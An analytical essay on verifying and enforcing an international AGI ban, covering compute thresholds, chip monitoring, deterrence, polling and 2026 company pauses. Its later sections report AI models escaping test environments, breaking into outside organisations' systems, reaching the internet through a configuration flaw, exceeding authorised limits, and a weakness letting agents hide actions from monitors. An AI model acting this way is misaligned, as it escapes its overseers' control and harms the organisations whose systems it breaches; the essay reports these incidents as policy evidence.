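In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker, Lennart Heim and colleagues concluded that states could eventually use six largely independent verification methods, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programmes. They warned that many of the technologies had yet to be built or thoroughly tested.

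Several mediocre detection methods can be effective together. If each of the six had only a 30% chance of exposing a secret project, and the chances were independent, the probability that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.7^6, or about 88%. But a government that controls a site, its staff and its records could probably defeat several methods at once, so the real probability would be lower.

Scher and colleagues are cautious about remote monitoring because they think today's chips have security holes that their owners could exploit. They cite a 2024 estimate that chips secure against a capable state would take two to five years to develop, and they had seen no significant progress when they wrote. Until such chips exist, they want inspectors on site. In 2026 Peter Barnett, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, was still urging governments to take these mechanisms beyond prototypes and demonstrations.

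An inspector can confirm that a data centre is switched off much more easily than that it is doing only what its owner claims. As Daley's comparison with missile silos and fermenters suggests, an inspector can't tell what a data centre is used for by looking at the building. Governments could probably verify a shutdown of the largest known data centres today, but this would end every useful service those data centres provide. Keeping those services running safely requires technology that nobody has yet shown to work against a determined government.

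### How better methods erode a threshold

Even perfect inspections would not keep a fixed limit on computation effective while training methods kept improving. If a dangerous model needs G times as much computation as an unmonitored cluster can supply, and the amount needed falls by a factor of r every year, the cluster could train the model after log G / log r years.

The MIRI draft gives a sense of the numbers. Sixteen H100s running for a year perform about 5 × 10^23 operations. If a dangerous model needs 5 × 10^26, the gap is 1,000. The first three rows below span the estimated range of yearly improvement, and the last two show what might happen if a ban slowed it down:

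| Yearly fall in the computation needed | A gap of 1,000 closes after | A gap of 10,000 closes after |
|---|---|---|
| 60 times | 1.7 years | 2.2 years |
| 10 times | 3 years | 4 years |
| 3 times | 6.3 years | 8.4 years |
| 1.5 times | 17 years | 23 years |
| 1.1 times | 72 years | 97 years |

Governments could respond by monitoring smaller clusters. Making the permitted cluster ten times weaker would widen the gap from 1,000 to 10,000, but this would gain them only about two years if the yearly improvement were threefold, and less than seven months if it were 60-fold. To keep up with even a threefold yearly improvement, governments would have to lower the limit from 16 chips to one in about two and a half years, and after that they would have to inspect ordinary people's computers.

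Slowing the improvement itself is far more effective. Cutting it from a factor of 3 a year to 1.5 would gain governments almost 11 years, and cutting it to 1.1 would gain them 66. Scher and colleagues would restrict research for this reason, though they say they are "not excited" about it. A cap on training would also slow research, but probably not by enough for a ban that has to last decades.

Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer reduced the computation that language models needed by a factor of about 7.2. Another invention of that size would immediately cut a 6.3-year margin to 4.5 years, perhaps without warning. A wholly different approach to AI might need so little computation that counting chips would be pointless.

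Whether governments could restrict research depends mostly on how many people can do it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff and that a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced work. Officials could keep in touch with a group of that size. But tens of millions of people may have basic technical knowledge of AI, and some could learn the rest. A small team with a new idea and ordinary computers would be very hard to detect. Restrictions are more likely to be effective against large projects that need money, staff and published results. Such projects have also driven most of the progress so far.

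### When AI systems do the research

Limits on research are designed for human researchers. If AI systems can do the work, a company can match a large laboratory by running many copies of one system, without hiring anybody. Interviewing human researchers would reveal little about such a project.

As a rough illustration, suppose that progress (on the logarithmic scale used above) is proportional to research effort. A ban that cut human effort by 90% would then lengthen the 6.3 years in the table to 63. If AI systems did enough research to bring total effort back to half its old level, the margin would fall to 12.6 years. If they brought it all the way back, the research restrictions would gain no time.

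This undermines a compromise in the MIRI plan. To preserve the benefits of AI, people could keep running existing models, and inspectors would mainly check that nobody was training new ones. Scher and colleagues thought this was safe because, as of August 2025, existing models didn't obviously seem able to do much to advance AI research. METR's more recent estimate for Anthropic suggests that today's models can. If the estimate is right, a treaty signed now would also have to control what people do with existing models.

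Detecting the use of AI models for forbidden AI research is much harder. A request to improve a training method looks much like any other programming task, and a finished model needs only a few chips to run. Inspectors might have to read users' requests or approve each model that a data centre runs. AI companies already look for some forbidden uses, such as help with biological weapons, but a company that wanted its model to do secret research would not report itself.

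### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Peter Barnett's ratings of reversibility in *The Closing Window* cover 15 developments, which he sorts into four groups:

| Group | Development | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Governments lose track of existing chips | Difficult |
| Hardware | They lose track of new chip production | Difficult |
| Hardware | Owners find ways to deceive chip monitoring | Yes |
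| Thresholds | Developers can train across many small sites | Difficult |
| Thresholds | Training methods keep improving | Almost impossible |
| Thresholds | New kinds of AI appear, or models improve a lot by running for longer | Almost impossible |
| Thresholds | Limits on research fail | Difficult |
| Dangerous models | Somebody trains one | Almost impossible |
| Dangerous models | Somebody publishes or steals one | Almost impossible |
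| Dangerous models | A model that can survive without human help gets loose | Almost impossible |
| Politics | Society comes to depend on AI or strongly supports it | Difficult |
| Politics | AI companies gain political influence | Yes |
| Politics | States refuse inspections | Yes |
| Politics | Nobody is willing to enforce the rules | Yes |
| Politics | Power spreads to more countries, or the United States and China go to war | Difficult |

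These ratings are one researcher's judgements, and some are debatable. For example, Barnett counts companies' political influence as reversible, but the influence of an industry that accounts for much of a country's growth could be as hard to reverse as the public's dependence on its products. He also helped to write the MIRI agreement, so his list is not an independent test of it, though he is unusually frank about how the agreement could fail.

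One development can also lead to another. According to Barnett, eight of them could lead directly to a ninth, somebody training a catastrophically dangerous model. His definition includes any model that could substantially help to build a more dangerous one, so an AI company may already have such a model if METR's estimate is right.

Training an AGI is hard to reverse because nobody can prove that they have deleted it. The biggest public models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines. A government could destroy every copy and still fail to convince its rivals that it had. Governments would have to monitor anyone who might be running the model, possibly forever.

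Barnett recommends several measures that would keep a ban possible without imposing one. Governments could require that new chips work only if they report their location. They could encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips, so that most chips stayed in a few large data centres. They could also station resident inspectors at AI companies, as American regulators do at nuclear plants. These measures would be useful even to a government that only wanted to slow AI down or enforce safety rules, so they are easier to defend than a ban.

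### Refusal by the major powers

A ban fails if a country capable of building AGI refuses to join. Scher and colleagues estimated that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up with the most advanced American AI. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody restrained other countries, one of them would probably catch up in a couple of years.

They reply that leaders who understood the danger would want to stop, and that the two biggest powers together could persuade or pressure almost everyone else. The second claim is plausible while the United States and its allies control most of the chip supply. Even Taiwan's disputed status need not be an obstacle, since Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The first claim is less certain, because inspections can build the trust that an assurance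 game requires but can't convince a government that the danger is real.

The MIRI draft allows its requirements to be phased in. The United States and China could start with hotlines and exchanges of information, then warn each other of large training runs, and accept binding limits later. Arms control has usually developed this way, and each step would give inspectors practice. But the gap in the erosion table would keep closing during the negotiations. If they took nine years, as they did for the first START treaty on nuclear weapons, the gap could close completely at any of the table's three faster rates.

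Aguirre suggests a quicker start, in which the American government would cite national security and ask companies to stop any training run above his cap. It would also tell other countries that it might lift the pause if they didn't pause too. The United States would risk little if the pause was short, and it would learn whether China was willing to reciprocate.

### Surveillance and concentrated power

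Nick Bostrom examined the most extreme form of enforcement in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb in a kitchen, ordinary policing would not be enough, because somebody would eventually make one. Bostrom imagined a system in which everyone wore a device that recorded them continuously and AI checked the recordings for signs of forbidden work. He thought this might prevent a catastrophe but could also help a tyrant hold power permanently, and he did not recommend it outright.

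A ban on AGI would not need mass surveillance at first. Hardly any individuals own more than 16 H100s, and Aguirre says his system could work by measuring the amount of computation, without access to anyone's data or models. But every change listed in the erosion table eventually leads towards Bostrom's world. If an ordinary computer could train a dangerous model, governments would have to monitor everyone's computers or give up enforcing the ban. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and say it would certainly be undesirable. The best protection against mass surveillance is therefore to keep dangerous AI dependent on scarce hardware, which requires limits on research.

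Those limits threaten freedom more immediately than chip tracking does. Officials would decide which ideas people could publish and teach, and a government could misuse a list of researchers and their jobs. Courts have not settled whether the American constitution allows such secrecy. In the closest case, in 1979, the government tried to stop a magazine from describing how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

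Scher and colleagues answer that building superintelligence is a greater threat to freedom. They argue that if anyone could control it, perhaps one to ten people would, and nobody else could overcome their advantage. This is a good reply to people who want to race for superintelligence, but it is less convincing to people who expect AI to improve gradually and spread widely. They would be accepting new state powers to prevent a concentration of power they don't expect. Narrow laws, independent courts and public reporting could limit abuse of these powers in democracies, but the draft can't ensure that other countries have any of these safeguards.

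### Enforcement by threat of force

A treaty doesn't prevent AGI if it leaves one determined builder alone, so its defenders have to explain what they would do about that builder. The MIRI draft allows force only as a last resort, and an attack must be proportionate, target only the dangerous project, and end when the danger does. Members would agree not to retaliate against an attack that met these conditions, but a country outside the treaty would have made no such agreement and might treat the bombing of its data centres as the start of a war.

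Hendrycks proposed a form of deterrence that needs no treaty in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), written with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that tried to dominate the world with AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project, starting with spying and cyberattacks and perhaps ending with missiles. That expectation should deter states from trying. The paper argued that something like this deterrence already existed, because large AI projects are easy to attack.

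The idea appeals to people who doubt that governments will keep promises, because it relies on each side acting out of self-interest. But it depends on noticing a dangerous project in time and agreeing on what counts as dangerous. AI development is a series of small advances, which are harder to recognize than a nuclear attack, so a rival might wait too long or strike too early. The threat would also deter only projects that look like a bid for dominance, so a company that gradually built AGI to sell to offices might never provoke an attack.

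Mistakes would be common even with good intelligence. Suppose analysts examine 1,000 suspicious buildings, only one of which contains a secret AI project, and wrongly identify 1% of the others as AI sites. They would make about ten false identifications for one real project. Inspections reduce this danger because inspectors can check a building before anyone attacks it. Deterrence is therefore safer when it supports a treaty than when it replaces one.

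Force works best against weaker states, as it has with nuclear weapons. If the United States or China broke the treaty, the other could not attack without risking nuclear war, and the cheater might reasonably expect its rival to hesitate to take that risk over a data centre. Scher and colleagues mention the alternative of giving each side a remote switch that could permanently disable the other's chips. This would make withdrawal much harder, but few armed forces would let a rival have the power to disable computers they depended on.

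### Chips that accumulate, and benefits that people lose

Under the MIRI draft, factories could keep making chips for permitted uses. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year during a five-year ban, there would be 32 times as many at the end. If the ban then collapsed, developers could jump straight to models they would otherwise have reached in steps, with less chance to learn from the models in between. Critics call this an overhang and conclude that a failed ban could be worse than none.

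The danger is smaller if people have built fewer chips. A ban would remove one of the main reasons to buy them, and the Executive Council could cap production. When the time came to raise the training limit, the Council could do so in small steps. None of this would help if a major power withdrew. To guard against that, governments could destroy existing chips and close the factories, which Scher and colleagues think might force a cheater to spend a decade or more rebuilding. They rejected this option because it would also end the useful services that run on those chips. They also thought good monitoring would be enough, so their choice was wrong if monitoring turns out to be weak.

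The objection that a ban would sacrifice benefits is harder to answer, and Scher and colleagues accept that some would be lost. People could keep their existing AI models and develop specialised ones for medicine, science and transport. Aguirre thinks such tools could provide most of what people want from AGI. But a general system might find cures that specialised ones miss, and during a ban lasting decades, some people would die who would otherwise have lived. The loss would be greatest if AGI turned out to be easy to control, which nobody could be sure of without building it.

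A shorter ban would be less burdensome, and Scher and colleagues concede that even five years might reduce the risk substantially. They want the option of a much longer ban because they don't know how long it would take to learn to control superintelligence. But the longer a ban lasts, the more likely people are to tire of its burdens.

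## How AI companies and governments have acted on calls to slow down

No government has adopted the MIRI draft or Aguirre's caps. But companies and governments have faced calls to slow down since 2023, and their responses are the most direct evidence on whether competitors can hold back.

On 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published the first big call to slow down. Its open letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they asked governments to impose one if the companies didn't quickly agree.

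No leading company paused. Google announced in May that it was training its next model, Gemini. Musk had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, less than two weeks before the letter appeared, and he launched it in July. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time, but that was because OpenAI wasn't ready to, and he criticised the letter for lacking technical detail. Other companies couldn't know exactly where the letter's limit was, and nobody could have checked whether they were keeping to it, because OpenAI had not revealed how much computation GPT-4 took.

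In October 2025 the institute went further with its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable, and strong public support. More than 100,000 people signed, among them the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. None of the heads of the leading AI companies did. Companies couldn't wait for this ban to expire, as they could with a six-month pause. But the statement didn't specify who would enforce the ban or how, which is partly why it attracted such different people. It also would have allowed an AGI that fell short of superintelligence. A year later Congress had not acted. In November 2026 Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, was still urging it to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence,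 according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

### How senators talked about inevitability

One possible reason Congress has not acted is that its members came to believe nobody could stop AI. Leach (2026) argues this in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, drawing on 15 hours of recordings from six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She grouped passages from the recordings by theme and found that industry witnesses repeatedly said AI would bring enormous benefits, its development was unavoidable, and American companies had to keep their lead so that AI would reflect American values. Senators took up these ideas.

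William Dally of Nvidia told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of the proposed pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared AI to a gold rush with hardly any police. Leach thinks the belief that AI development can't be stopped made legislators' work easier, since there is no point in debating whether to allow something that will happen anyway.

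The hearings are good evidence that senators talked this way, but they only weakly support the claim that the industry persuaded them to. Leach coded the statements alone, set out to look for ideas that served the industry, and gives examples without counting how often each idea came up. She also has no record of what the senators believed beforehand. Booker mentioned the genie at the first hearing, in May 2023, before Dally testified at the third, in September. Blumenthal dismissed the pause at a hearing where two of the three witnesses, Bengio and Russell, had signed the letter asking for it.

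Leach also overstates how much the industry dominated the hearings. She writes that ten of the 16 participants represented the industry, but she lists 21 witnesses. She classes only eight of them simply as current industry members, and reaches ten by including Bengio and Gary Marcus, two academics who have been prominent critics of the AI companies.

Blumenthal had doubts about a pause but still wanted regulation. In September 2023 he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed that companies should need a licence from an independent body to develop the most advanced models. Congress never passed the proposal, but because Blumenthal made it despite his doubts, senators' belief in inevitability can't fully explain the lack of a law.

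Leach points out that witnesses called AI inevitable but also warned that heavy regulation would stifle it. Both claims can be true if regulation in one country would only move the work to another. In that case, the witnesses were arguing from competition between countries, and an international agreement would be an answer to that argument.

### What the public wants

Voters have been much more willing than senators to consider a pause, although support depends on how the question is asked. In April 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 American adults whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and 69% said yes. The research group Rethink Priorities put a similar question to 2,444 Americans that spring and estimated support at 51%, with 25% opposed. About a fifth chose the neutral answer that Rethink Priorities offered, so some of the people who told YouGov they supported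 a pause may not have felt strongly.

In the Future of Life Institute's autumn 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults, 64% said that superintelligence should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe, or should never be developed. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. Those who want proof of safety first might drop their opposition if companies could convince them that their systems were safe, so the 64% is better evidence of support for delay than for permanent prevention. None of these questions measured what people would give up for a pause, such as better versions of the AI tools they use at work.

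### What companies paused in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, had committed the company to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported in February that Anthropic had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what *Racing to the Precipice* predicts, since the leading team in that model can be only as cautious as its lead allows.

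But accidents soon led companies to pause. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that its forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability, the highest on the company's scale.

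OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes its response to the break-in. The company immediately stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then decided case by case which could resume. For two weeks it also stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August but continued smaller ones. OpenAI released Astra in early September.

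At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed a similar problem: its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured security tests. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company reported that it had halted external tests of hacking ability and had paused its higher-risk training environments (simulated settings in which models practise tasks) for several weeks.

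OpenAI's new safeguards failed on 20 September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time the company paused training of its most capable models, as well as tests and other work in which those models used tools. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and reached the live internet, so the company had good reason to pause.

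OpenAI fixed the flaws and now trains its most advanced models offline, using stored copies of web pages. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that offline training will continue until improved safeguards "justify broader internet access", but that OpenAI hasn't said what the improvements would be. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had found further weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two groups that it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards on its released products, but the groups had not verified this.

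The company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed holding back this model among the ways the company was pacing its work. A newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had followed by the end of the month.

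| What the company held back | What came before | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Hugging Face break-in, signs of critical hacking ability | Two weeks, by mid-August |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | The same | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | Break-ins during security tests | Several weeks in the summer |
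| OpenAI: training and tool use by its most capable models | A research model reached the internet | 11 days, until 1 October |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model exceeded its authority in tests | Still held back on 18 November |

### Pausing a product and giving up AGI

OpenAI stopped twice within two months while its rivals carried on, and it reported that its new security measures had caused great cost and delays to its research. These real cases of restraint contradict the crudest form of the argument from competition, which implies that no company will stop unless its rivals do too.

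The two training pauses were also short, lasting 25 days in total, about a seventh of the six-month lead that Scher and colleagues thought American companies had over Chinese ones. The actual delay was shorter still, since other research continued during the August pause. Rival American companies may have been much closer behind, but OpenAI needed only a small lead over them to survive a two-week pause.

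The extra monitoring may slow development more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as the work being monitored. A company with a fixed number of chips could therefore do only 1/1.2, or about 83%, as much of that work. If it monitored everything this way for a year, it would lose the equivalent of 61 days of computing. The real loss is smaller because OpenAI doesn't monitor all its work this closely. But a rival that skipped the monitoring would have an advantage for as long as it did so, which makes continued monitoring a harder test of a company's restraint than a short pause.

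OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop. It has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and a company whose products break into other people's computers can expect lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. Slow companies lose customers to competitors, but reckless ones can too if the harm is visible and people know who caused it. The danger that AGI might escape human control, however, may not become visible in time, so a developer that saw no break-ins might conclude that it was safe to go on.

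The companies paused their work intending to resume it. OpenAI has promised to slow or stop work on systems it is "unable to sufficiently safeguard", which implies that it will build any system it thinks it can safeguard. Its mission is still to make sure AGI benefits everyone, and it restarted its training once it was satisfied with the repairs. None of these pauses involved a company holding back a model it considered safe but too close to AGI. The events of 2026 are therefore good evidence that companies can delay particular systems on their own, but almost no evidence about whether they could give up the goal of building AGI.

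The pauses could still make prevention easier. They gave companies practice at stopping large training runs, which a treaty would require. They also exposed a weakness in relying on companies' own announcements, since in an assurance game a pause can reassure others only if they know it is still happening. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but didn't announce this until 23 October, so for three weeks anyone relying on its last public statement would have thought it was still paused.

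### Attempts to slow down together

Several company leaders have said that pausing alone isn't enough. Altman wrote in a statement about the August pause that the whole field would have to coordinate on shared safety standards, but that OpenAI would act unilaterally in the meantime (quoted in *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that there was great urgency to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI" (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

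An open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps: putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." But Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had already delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

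Amodei and Altman thus made a firm promise only to let evaluators work inside their companies, which does not itself slow development. Such evaluators, like the METR researchers who have already worked inside Anthropic, can tell whether a company is training a new model and could later check that it was keeping to an agreement. But neither leader promised to stop at a particular level of capability if the other did, which is the promise they need if the argument from competition is right. Agreeing with an essay also doesn't commit anyone to slowing down. Musk signed the 2023 letter while he was setting up a company to compete with OpenAI.

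The companies can't easily solve this by themselves. If rivals agree to hold back their products, they may break competition law, even if their motive is safety. Zuckerberg's position is another obstacle, because a company that doesn't join could gain customers and researchers from those that do. A government could solve both problems by imposing the same limit on every company.

The American government chose a weaker measure. On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for all AI. The Associated Press reported that the companies would police themselves. They agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. It shows that the main American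 competitors will sign a common document when the president asks them to, but since it sets no limit on what they may build, we can't infer that they would sign one that required them to give up much.

### Washington and Beijing

Trump has repeatedly refused to call for more restraint. VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence (SI), which he considers almost completely good. After the November summit in Shenzhen, he said he was open to reasonable rules, but not ones that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. He also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*).

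The United States and China have nevertheless begun to talk about the risks. In September they agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese government called them an "AI Dialogue". Both governments expected the next exchange in November at the latest.

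On 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These aims are modest, but inspectors would need similar methods to enforce a treaty. Warning each other about incidents is also close to the first steps suggested in the MIRI draft.

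Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should never carry out major military actions by itself. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi had called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control. It is unclear whether officials also held the separate session of the dialogue that the two governments had promised.

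The agreement on military decisions does not appear in any written statement from the talks, and neither government has explained how the other could check compliance. It extends an understanding from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both agreements restrict only how militaries use AI, so a government could comply fully while building AGI as fast as possible. An army also gives up little by keeping a person in charge, unless machines become so much faster that waiting for the person loses battles.

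Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories must stay ahead because they were the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened the limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports his view that China is ordering few of the Nvidia chips it is still allowed to buy while it tries to develop its own, and that it is probably many years behind.

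These chip limits may be slowing AI development in China, but they also give China more reason to build its own supply chain, which could make a later agreement harder to enforce.

The statements from Washington fit the argument from competition well. If Trump really thinks that whoever wins the AI race wins everything, he would need to be very confident that China was holding back before he did the same. If he also thinks the technology is almost entirely good, he may see too little risk to hold back even if he were sure that China had stopped, in which case better inspections alone would not persuade him.

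But leaders' public statements are also bargaining positions, and a president who wanted a treaty might still boast about winning the AI race. Neither Trump nor Xi has publicly offered to stop developing more advanced AI if the other does. Either would lose little if he made that offer conditional on inspections and the other refused. They expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.
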